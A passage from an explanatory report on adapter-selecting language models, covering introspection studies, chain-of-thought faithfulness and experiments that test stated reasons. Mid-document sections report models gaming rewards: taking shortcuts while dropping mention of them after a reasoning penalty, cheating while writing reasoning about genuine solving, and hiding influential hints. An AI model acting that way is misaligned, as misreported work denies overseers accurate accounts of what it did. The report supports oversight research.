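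Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the models that failed Ferrara's test. One possible reason for the different results is that Zou and colleagues injected meaningful concepts. When they used random directions of the same size, accuracy fell below chance. Lindsey also found that Claude detected random vectors only when they were much stronger, and then in only 9 of 100 runs. An adapter's correction is not random, but it is not a single clear concept like "dust" either.

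Zou and colleagues also found a mechanism that could explain why information inside a model doesn't reach its answer. It involves attention heads, which move information between tokens. In these models, a few "router" heads help select which word to report, while a group of "gate" heads in earlier layers influences whether the model reports a change at all. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, the models mostly stopped reporting changes, even if the router heads still had the location. Something similar may have happened in Ferrara's models, but nobody has checked.

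Rubin, Timmel and colleagues showed in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026) that the result depends heavily on the layer where researchers make the change. They altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B and asked the model which one it was. The model was right 89.6% of the time when the change was at the first layer and 37.7% when it was six layers later, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A failure at one layer therefore doesn't show that a model is generally unable to report such changes.

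In the same study, a linear probe identified the altered sentence with 98.3% accuracy very early in training, when the model's own answers were still at chance, and with 37.2% accuracy before any training. The injections were four times the size of typical activations and left a trace that was very easy to find, so a model that can report them might still be unable to report anything subtler about its computation.

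In these tasks, the model can also compare the altered sentence with eight normal ones. But an adapter normally changes the processing of every token in the conversation, so the model would have nothing unaltered to compare with.

### Causal bypass

If models can't by default detect which adapter is active, an operator might train them to. But they might learn to give the right answer for the wrong reason. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, use the term causal bypass for a self-report that relies on something correlated with the internal state rather than on the state itself. For example, a model might say "SQL" because the question mentions a database.

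Researchers fine-tuned models to report simple internal values, such as how active a certain neuron was at a certain word. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value while the model was running. A model that reads the neuron should report the new value. For neurons in the second layer, the reports sometimes tracked the new values well, with correlations of up to 0.86 when the word came just before the question. For neurons in late layers, the reports were mostly unrelated to the new values.

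Their test therefore has two parts, and a model has to pass both.

| Ordinary runs | Runs with a replaced value | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Inaccurate | Causal bypass |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The model detects the replacement but can't read the natural value |
| Accurate | Accurate | The report follows the internal value |

With adapters, the first part of the test would let the selector choose as usual, and the second would load the medical adapter for a database question without telling the model. If the model still answers "SQL", it has been inferring the adapter from the question.

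Tang and colleagues reduced the problem by including replaced values in the training. Their method minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

L = wL₁ + (1 − w)L₂ + βL₃

L₁ is the error on natural values, L₂ is the error on replaced values, and L₃ measures how far the model's ordinary text predictions have drifted from the original model's. The training greatly improved the reports on replaced values and slightly improved those on natural values. The benefit was larger on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. However, the skill did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training, so a model trained this way to recognise 30 adapters might well fail to recognise a thirty-first. The main experiments also used small models, with one or two billion weights.

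### Reporting what an adapter taught

Models can sometimes report accurately on themselves without being trained to do so. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, then asked the models to state the weights. Singh and colleagues describe the reports as accurate but note, as Plunkett and colleagues did, that the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing their decisions as they made them.

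Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with LoRA adapters. They invented preferences for 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. Each product has five features, such as noise and price, and the character prefers the one with the higher score:

U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

Each x is a feature on a scale from 0 to 1, and each p is a hidden weight. The training data contain only choices, not the weights. After training, the researchers inferred from the model's choices which weights it was using, and in separate conversations they asked it to state them.

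Early in training, the weights Qwen3-32B used in its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its stated weights correlated at only about 0.25 with the ones it used. Later, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. So the model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it chose. Smaller models never learned to describe their choices accurately, and the stated weights of the 4B and 8B versions correlated negatively with the ones they used.

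The accurate adapter stored the preferences five or six layers earlier in the network than the inaccurate one. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model can report the preferences only if they are available early enough. In support of this, a 14-billion-weight model gave much better reports when the adapter covered only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers. Across 32 pairs of adapters, choosing and reporting also relied on more similar parts of the adapter in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones (a similarity of 0.34, against 0.08). This is some evidence that the reports came from the same source as the choices.

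A model can therefore describe what one adapter does much better than what another does, even when both adapters do their job equally well. But the questions named the character, so the model didn't have to detect which adapter was loaded.

### Reporting which expert ran

The closest task to naming an active adapter is naming the expert that a mixture-of-experts model's router prefers. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained such models to answer questions like which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". The answers are easy to check because software can record the router's choice.

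A model could do quite well at this task by learning which expert usually handles each word. To discourage that shortcut, Geiping gave little weight in training to examples where the usual expert was the right answer. Training also changes the routing, so the software took each correct answer from the model's current run, not from an earlier version. Models from several families learned the task to some degree, including one with 256 experts per layer. The main model could still do it in conversations longer than those it was trained on.

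Geiping then tried cases in which the text alone did not determine the answer. Tiny rounding differences sometimes change which of two nearly tied experts the router picks. The model usually named one of the two but did no better than chance at identifying which one had run. In other runs, Geiping overrode the router. The best-trained models stayed above chance for some of these changes, but not when Geiping replaced the top expert with a random one.

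That last case most resembles silently swapping one adapter for another. Perhaps the models had learned to predict the router's normal choice instead of detecting which expert ran. Geiping's explanation is that the wrong expert may damage the processing the model needs to answer the question. An adapter might be easier to detect, because it usually affects many layers and every token, while an expert affects one layer and only some tokens. But the adapter also changes the weights that produce the answer, so a model with a narrow enough SQL adapter might reply to the question in SQL.

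## When a model gives a reason, how often is it the real one?

When a base model selects an adapter, its trace usually includes a reason, such as "this is a legal question, so I will use the legal adapter". A reader will naturally take this as the cause of the choice. People explain their own choices similarly, and psychologists have found that these explanations can be wrong even when people believe them.

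### Reasons that people give

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their own behaviour as an onlooker would, by thinking of a plausible cause.

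In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of face photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. In the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes mentioning details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

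In both experiments, the researchers made the real cause something people would not think of. The results therefore show that sincere reasons can be wrong, but not how often everyday reasons are wrong. The best-known tests of language models have the same limitation.

### Hints that models don't mention

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of multiple-choice problem. The models wrote out their reasoning step by step, in a "chain of thought", before answering. The researchers added cues to the prompts, either by making (A) the correct answer to every worked example or by having the user suggest an answer. When these cues pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported an answer favoured by the cue, and only one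 mentioned the cue.

In one problem, the model had to judge whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. With an ordinary prompt, it wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football, so the sentence was plausible. After a series of examples whose answer was always (A), it wrote that "the eighteen" probably belonged to American football or golf, so the sentence was implausible. Someone who saw only the second explanation would think the model was confused about football and would have no reason to suspect that the order of the answers had influenced it.

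Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length before they answer. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

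They also trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Similar cues are common in adapter selection. A trigger word, a promotional description or the format template in the prompt can affect a tool call, and none of them is likely to appear in a reason about the subject of the request.

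### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, whereas hint tests compare a model's answers on different prompts. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the total at about 92, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The model combined these results to get 95.

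When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method gives 95, but the model had used a different one. The researchers think the model learned to explain addition from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding.

The model gave this explanation after answering, and had written no steps while doing the sum. The same study found that steps written before an answer can be genuine. The model's internal computation matched its written steps on a problem involving the square root of 0.64, but the model made up a value when a problem needed the cosine of a large number, which it could not calculate. When a user suggested an answer to a cosine problem of this kind, the model worked backwards from the suggestion, choosing intermediate numbers that would lead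 to it. The written reasoning looks like ordinary working in all three cases.

Careful reading is not a good way to tell whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests detection methods on five datasets of model reasoning already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. On reasoning from a Qwen3 model, a language model that judged only the text was right 57.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that also used the model's activations, and how they changed across layers and over the course of the reasoning, was right 74.9% of the time. These results support Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging faithfulness by how good an explanation looks, but even the classifier was wrong about a quarter of the time, so it would not settle many individual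 cases.

### What happens when developers penalise the text

Training can make stated reasons less reliable. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

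Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. Developers who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away.

If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number it discussed openly fell only from about 89 to about 80. On these assumptions, the penalty reduced how much the model wrote about shortcuts much more than it reduced the number of shortcuts it admitted to.

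In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

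A penalty can have this effect without targeting shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training open models on tasks where they could cheat. Some runs included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original text predictions. In those runs, the paper reports, the models learned to cheat but wrote reasoning about really solving the problem. Perhaps honest-looking reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written. Such an explanation is worse than one that leaves out a hint, because it describes work the model did not do.

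### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

Some researchers think hint tests have made stated reasoning look worse than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation involves a huge number of interacting parts, so any short account must leave most of them out. A hint test checks for one omission, which the researchers running it chose in advance.

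Suppose a user says that the answer to a chemistry question is probably B. The model writes three sentences of chemistry that support B, then answers B. The remark may have led the model to generate evidence for B, and that evidence may have led to the answer. If so, the three sentences are a real part of how the model reached B, even though they omit the user's remark. The paper uses mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step, and finds that reasoning can carry the influence of a hint without mentioning the hint.

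Hint tests can also overstate faithfulness, because a model may mention a hint that made no difference to its answer, and the test could then count the reasoning as faithful. The results also depend on what researchers count as mentioning a hint. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves hint tests out of its comparison of faithfulness measures for this reason.

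A hint test only provides data when a hint changes the model's answer, and simple hints change newer models' answers less often. As models improve, the test yields fewer usable cases, and these may be increasingly unusual.

The incompleteness argument is convincing as a criticism of the word "unfaithful", but it is less reassuring to someone who relies on the explanation, because some omissions matter much more than others. If a doctor recommends a drug and explains its benefits accurately but doesn't mention being paid by the manufacturer, the explanation is incomplete, and the patient would still feel misled. Similarly, an accurate but incomplete reason doesn't help an auditor find out whether boastful descriptions are steering a selector.

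### Does the model use the reasoning it writes?

A different way to test stated reasoning is to change or remove it and see whether the answer changes. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence in turn and made it answer immediately. If pᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence i, the contribution of that sentence is

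Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

They call the sentence with the largest Δᵢ the commitment boundary. Confidence usually jumped at this point instead of rising gradually. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest.

Much of the reasoning came after the boundary and had little effect. The boundary was near the midpoint on average but varied by model. Gemma-4-26B's answer was often settled after only 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b's after 43–68%. The later text often included phrases that suggest doubt or checking, even though the answer was by then unlikely to change.

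The text before the boundary did affect the model's answer. When the researchers changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard mathematics problems, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs if the changes came before the boundary and 95% if they came after it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the model could still read the correct earlier steps when the changes came after the boundary. But it does show that models can depend heavily on some of what they write.

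The researchers studied only problems on which reasoning made a clear difference, and dropped those the model could answer correctly without it. The results therefore provide little evidence about easy decisions, where the model may have settled on an answer before it writes anything. Choosing an adapter for an obvious database question is probably an easy decision of this kind.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features, or concepts, that were active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after written reasoning. Removing the shared features from the direct run made the original answer much less likely, while removing the same number of other features had almost no effect. So, at least in these models of up to nine billion weights, answering after reasoning involved many of the same concepts that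 supported the direct answer.

That is a point in favour of written reasoning, but the researchers found that some important shared concepts never appeared in the text. The amount of overlap was also a poor guide to its importance. Cases with above-average overlap were only 8% more likely than usual to show an above-average effect when the researchers removed the shared features.

These tests and hint tests don't all measure the same quality. Sun, Wang and colleagues trained models to do better on one measure of faithfulness at a time and checked whether others improved. Among measures based on damaging the written reasoning, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. If all the measures tracked the same thing, we would expect them to improve together much more reliably. So a claim that a model's reasons are "faithful" means little unless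 we know which test was used.

### Do explanations help others predict the model?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a model's explanation of one answer should help a reader predict its answers to similar questions. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability, because the reader has to predict what the model would do if the input were different.

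In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, sees the description, the decision, and a description of a similar patient who differs in one or two features. It predicts what the first model will decide about the similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar patients come from the same real dataset, so the differences are realistic.

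Let A₀ be the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. The normalised simulatability gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The top of the fraction is the improvement, and the bottom is the largest improvement possible. A score of 1 means the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 means they don't help, and a negative score means they make predictions worse. For Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 71.18% to 81.44%, so the score was 10.26/28.82, or about 0.356, which means the explanations removed about 36% of the errors.

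Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Newer models have since replaced those three. Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11.0% for Qwen3-0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma-3-4B. Beyond a modest size, bigger models did not reliably give more useful explanations.

Any sensible explanation might help, even one from someone who didn't know how the model decided. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table gives the scores for the top three models in each family.

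| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, models' own explanations were better. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. Some of the advantage could come from access to their own earlier reasoning, but the Gemma models had an advantage too, and they don't produce separate reasoning. A model could have this kind of knowledge without being able to notice an altered activation, or the reverse.

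In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave their job. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet 4.5's was based on a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. When the researchers increased the employee's time at the company and level of education, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors predicted the model's new answer correctly when they had its own explanation and incorrectly when they had the other model's.

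But such cases are not typical. The other model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, depending on the family. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's view that the reasons people give are often the ones an onlooker would suggest. The remaining 5–12% may understate how much of the benefit reflects how the model really decides, because models with similar training may use similar criteria, which would make an outsider's explanation accurate too. Still, only a small part of the benefit clearly depends on self-knowledge.

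Some of the benefit may also come from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too many changed answers. When the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of cases without explanations and 18.2% with them. The two predictors that were most accurate without explanations gained only about five points of accuracy from them, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

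Some explanations failed badly, which the averages don't show. For 5–15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although its stated principle implied going straight again.

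Explanations were much less useful for moral dilemmas, where the average score was 6.0%, than for predicting diabetes, where it was 42.8%. Gemma-3-12B scored −30.4% on moral dilemmas, so predictors would have done better to ignore its explanations. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two people differed in education or occupation, but differences in race, sex or age had little effect. The failures therefore did not usually look like attempts to hide prejudice.

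### Do explanations help people?

The predictors in that study were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people. Participants saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it.

Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain is roughly 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance, but the increase in confidence was much larger. If people react to selection traces in the same way, showing users a reason for each adapter could increase their trust without improving their understanding. Shekar and Krishnan's claim about "user trust" would then be a mixed recommendation for the traces.

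Language-model judges gained much more in the same study, about 15 percentage points for a strong judge and 31 for a weak one. The judges could apparently decline to guess when they thought they had too little information, so some of their gain may come from answering more often. A large benefit for models also doesn't guarantee one for people.

The participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when GPT-4 stated a rule that also applied to the second question. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, and a participant used this to correctly predict an answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Persuasive details that had no bearing on the next answer seemed to mislead participants. One participant changed a correct prediction after reading a comparison between mail carriers and workers in more dangerous jobs.

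Hong and Roth don't claim that the explanations are faithful to GPT-4's internal process. This is sensible, because an explanation can help people predict a model's behaviour by reminding them of relevant facts, even if it misdescribes how the model works.

### What this means for a one-line reason

The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible because the studies measure different things. Suppose a base model nearly always picks the legal adapter when a request contains the word "contract", and writes "this is a legal question" each time. An observer who believes this reason will predict most of its choices correctly, because most requests about contracts are legal questions.

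A user mentions a catering contract and asks how much rice to cook for 40 guests. The model writes that this is a legal question and loads the legal adapter. Its reason would fail a hint test because it leaves out the word that caused the choice, "contract". The model would probably still choose the legal adapter if the software deleted the reason before the model wrote its command, so the reason would also fail a test of whether the model uses what it writes. The same reason can still be a good guide to the model's choices on ordinary requests.

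A one-line reason is almost certain to be incomplete. It has no room for the format template, the other adapters on the list and the wording of their descriptions, even if the model could detect their influence. An engineer therefore can't conclude that a factor was unimportant just because the reason omits it. Longer reasons might cover more causes, but they aren't necessarily more useful. Mayne and colleagues found that short explanations written for users, averaging 135 words, helped predictors more than the models' full reasoning, which averaged 722 words.

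Text before a tool call can influence it, as Sun, Liu and colleagues found when their software began each reply with a probe's result. But when the model writes its own reason for an easy choice, the reason may only describe a decision already made.

A reason that just repeats the adapter's label does little to help someone predict the model's choices. Someone who sees a request and the list of adapters can already guess most choices. If they are right 95% of the time, the reason can improve their accuracy by at most five percentage points. A more specific reason can help more. For example, "The user asks who pays if the agreement ends early, which depends on contract law" suggests that the model would choose differently if the user only wanted the agreement translated. A specific reason is also easier to prove wrong, which is an advantage in an explanation.

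Nobody appears to have measured the simulatability gain of a model's reasons for choosing adapters. Mayne and colleagues tested choices between two answers, whereas a model may have to choose from a library of 30 adapters.

Training a model to give better-sounding reasons could make those reasons less accurate. Designers might mark down a reason such as "the request contains the word 'contract'" because it makes the selector look crude. Google's experience suggests that the model could then stop mentioning the word but keep relying on it. The crude reason may be more useful to an engineer than a polished one, because it shows what to fix.

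## What experiment would show that a reported choice explains the behaviour?

People may take "the legal adapter handled this question" to mean that the adapter caused the answer, that the model's stated reason led to the choice, that the model knows which adapter is active, or that seeing the adapter's name helps users understand the system. Any of these can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own experiment.

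| Claim | What researchers change | Control | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adapter caused the behaviour | Force the adapter on, then remove it | Another adapter of the same size | The behaviour is about as common without the adapter, or with the control |
| The stated reason caused the choice | Change the feature that the reason cites | Change a feature that it doesn't cite | The choice survives the change to the cited feature, or flips with the uncited one |
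| The model knows its adapter | Swap the adapter silently | Sham runs and a text-only observer | The answers don't follow the swaps, or the observer does as well |
| The report informs people | Show people the adapter's name | Show them only the query | They predict the system's behaviour no better |

### Forcing the adapter on and off

Researchers first have to define the behaviour, such as "the answer is a number" or "the answer advises the user not to sign". They then run the same queries with the adapter forced on, with no adapter, and with a control adapter, and make two comparisons:

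effect of the adapter = P(behaviour, adapter on) − P(behaviour, no adapter)

effect of its particular training = P(behaviour, adapter on) − P(behaviour, control adapter)

Forcing the adapter on means loading it regardless of what the selector would have chosen. The prompt also has to stay the same. If an adapter has its own prompt template, as in Adaptive Minds, removing both together would not show which one had affected the behaviour.

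The control adapter modifies the same matrices at the same rank, but its training data are unrelated. It is included because almost any adapter may disturb a model a little, for example by shortening its answers. The run with no adapter is still necessary because Lee and colleagues found that adapters often do worse than the base model outside their own domain. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 62% of runs with the legal adapter, 60% with no adapter and 40% with the control. Comparing the legal adapter only with the control would greatly overestimate its effect.

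Ge's single-skill tests already have this design, because the Fauxjson and Fauxthon adapters have the same rank and can serve as controls for each other. On Fauxjson translation, the 95% interval for the pass rate is about 33% to 60% with the Fauxjson adapter, and 0% to 7% with the Fauxthon adapter or no adapter. The Fauxjson adapter therefore clearly caused the improvement.

Shekar and Krishnan also forced specialist adapters on and compared them with the base model. Their SQL adapter raised accuracy on 300 database questions from 12.3% to 41.7%. The smallest of their nine gains was on quantum-computing code, where correct answers rose from 16 (10.6%) to 23 (15.2%) out of 151 problems. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the 95% interval for that gain is about −3 to +12 percentage points, so the adapter may have done nothing useful.

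A looser test adds an adapter to the library and lets the system decide when to use it. When Shi and colleagues added a code adapter, accuracy rose from 26.5% to 29.0% on the science test MegaScience, from 40.0% to 40.5% on SciBench, and from 14.0% to 16.0% on the data-science test DS-1000. These gains measure the average effect of having the adapter available, across all tasks in each test. If the system loads an adapter for only a tenth of tasks, and the adapter has no effect on the rest, its effect when loaded is ten times the average.

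### One true record and two behaviours

In an invented example, a legal adapter has learned to label contract clauses by number, much as the one in Adaptive Minds did. Users paste in a clause and ask what type it is and whether they should sign. Researchers run 1,000 such queries in each condition.

| Behaviour | Legal adapter | No adapter | Control adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the clause type as a number | 100% | 0% | 0% |
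| Advises the user not to sign | 62% | 60% | 61% |

The adapter raises the rate of numbered answers by 100 points. It raises the rate of advice not to sign by two points compared with no adapter, and by one point compared with the control. The 95% interval for a difference between two rates is roughly

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With 1,000 queries in each condition and rates of 0.62 and 0.60, the difference is 0.02 ± 0.043, or about −2 to +6 percentage points. It could easily be due to chance.

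The log has the same correct entry for all 1,000 runs with the legal adapter. That entry explains why the answers contain numbers, but it doesn't explain much about why the system told a user not to sign, because the system gives that advice about as often without the adapter.

The adapter could still affect the advice, since the interval extends to six points. Ferrara used an equivalence test for a similar problem, to check whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. If the researchers decided beforehand that anything under five points was negligible, 1,000 queries would not be enough. If the difference stayed at two points, they would need slightly more than 2,000 queries per condition to bring the top of the interval below five.

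Averages can also hide changes to individual answers. A rise of two points means 20 more answers that advise against signing. The adapter may have changed only those 20 answers, or 300 in one direction and 280 in the other. In the second case, the adapter would matter a great deal to individual users even though the average barely moved.

The researchers should therefore compare the answers query by query. They should also run each query twice with the same adapter, because random sampling alone will change some answers. Comparing by query can also be more precise. If 40 answers changed towards "don't sign" and 20 changed away from it, the interval would be about 0.5 to 3.5 points, which indicates a small but probably real effect.

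### Why logs can't settle it

A year of logs can't replace this experiment, because the adapters receive different kinds of questions. In the example, the logs might show that 62% of the legal adapter's answers advise against signing, compared with almost none of the SQL adapter's. But the SQL adapter receives database questions, not questions about whether to sign a contract, so this difference isn't strong evidence that the legal adapter causes the advice.

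*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for routers that choose between whole models. The query is a confounder because it affects both the choice of model and the quality of the answer. If a router sends the hardest queries to the largest model, that model may look worse in the logs than it is.

Analysts can sometimes correct for confounding by comparing similar queries that went to different models. This fails when the selector is a fixed function of the query. Write the selector as a = s(q), where q is the query and a is the adapter. The effect of the adapter on that query is

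P(behaviour | q, adapter s(q)) − P(behaviour | q, no adapter)

The log contains only answers given with the selected adapter. Suppose one engineer thinks the legal adapter makes the system answer legal questions in numbers, and another thinks the base model always answers them that way. Both would expect the same log, so a longer log can't show which of them is right. To find out, they would have to run the base model on a legal question without the adapter.

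Statisticians call the missing requirement overlap, or positivity. For each kind of query, every option being compared must have had some chance of being selected. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that when overlap fails completely, the data contain no information about outcomes in the region without overlap. Common remedies, such as dropping the cases without overlap, change which population the answer applies to.

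Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, show how a standard method breaks down. It estimates the results of a new selection policy by giving each logged result a weight:

weight = probability under the new policy / probability under the logged policy

Suppose an operator wants to know what would happen if half of all legal queries went to the base model. The weight is 0.5/1, or 0.5, for the legal adapter and 0.5/0, which is undefined, for the base model. The method in effect counts the missing results as zero. Tanaka and colleagues found a way around this problem for ranked lists such as search results, where users may click on any of several items. An adapter system usually shows only one answer, so it lacks this variation in clicks.

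*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses cases near a selector's decision boundary, which are one partial exception. If a selector matches embeddings, some queries might be almost equally close to the legal and finance adapters, so that a trivial difference in wording decides between them. Comparing those queries is nearly as good as an experiment, but it only reveals the effect on borderline queries. Another partial exception is a base model that samples its choice, because it will sometimes pick different adapters for the same query. But if it picks the legal adapter 99% of the time, only about ten in 1,000 legal queries will get a different one.

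A better approach is to choose some adapters at random. *RouterWorld* (2026), which studies routers that see results only for the model they picked, starts them off with a log of uniformly random choices. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that uniform random choice is the best way to collect data when nobody knows which policy the data will be used to evaluate. It also warns that this produces many bad choices and can make the estimates very noisy. With 30 adapters, 1,000 random choices would give each adapter only about 33 queries. An operator who wants to learn about the legal adapter alone would do better to send one small random share of legal queries to the base model and another to a control adapter.

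For single-step requests, the operator can rerun old queries and discard the answers instead of experimenting on users. Shekar and Krishnan report an average of 3.48 seconds per routed request on one graphics processor. At that speed, the 3,000 runs in the legal example would take about three hours.

### Changing the cited feature

A model's stated reason for choosing an adapter usually cites a feature of the query, such as its being a legal question. To test the reason, researchers change that feature, keep the rest of the query as similar as possible, and see whether the selection changes. They then do the same with features the reason doesn't mention. For the catering contract, four queries, with and without each feature, would separate the effect of the legal question from that of the word "contract".

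| Query | Legal question? | Contains "contract"? |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays if our catering contract ends early? | Yes | Yes |
| Who pays if our caterer cancels? | Yes | No |
| Our catering contract is for 40 guests. How much rice do we need? | No | Yes |
| We are feeding 40 guests. How much rice do we need? | No | No |

The model's stated reason is supported if it picks the legal adapter only for the two questions about who pays, and wrong if it picks that adapter only when the word "contract" appears. If it picks the legal adapter for every query except the last, either feature alone is enough to trigger the choice. Researchers who started from the top query and changed one feature at a time would then see no change in the selection, and might wrongly conclude that neither feature mattered. Mayne and colleagues similarly criticise tests that vary a single concept, and their own pairs of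 questions differ in up to two features.

Four queries are weak evidence, so a test would need hundreds of such sets. Researchers would also need to measure how often the selection changes when they reword a query without changing its meaning. If the stated reason is right, changing the cited feature should change the selection much more often than rewording does, and changing an uncited feature should not.

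Researchers could also edit the reasoning line, replacing "legal" with "medical" before the model writes its command. If the model still loads the legal adapter, the written reason had little influence on the choice. But the model might have chosen that adapter because the query was a legal question, so a written reason can be correct about the query even if the model doesn't use the text.

Published work has come close to this test. Gong and colleagues changed one verb in a request and found that this reversed the decision about whether to call a tool. Anand and Chattaraj changed one property of a tool at a time. Neither experiment was designed to check models' stated reasons. That would require collecting a reason for each choice and comparing it with the features that changed the choice. Mayne and colleagues did compare explanations with later choices, but the choices were not between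 tools or adapters. One was a moral dilemma in which swapping the men and women reversed GPT-5.2's decision.

### Swapping adapters silently

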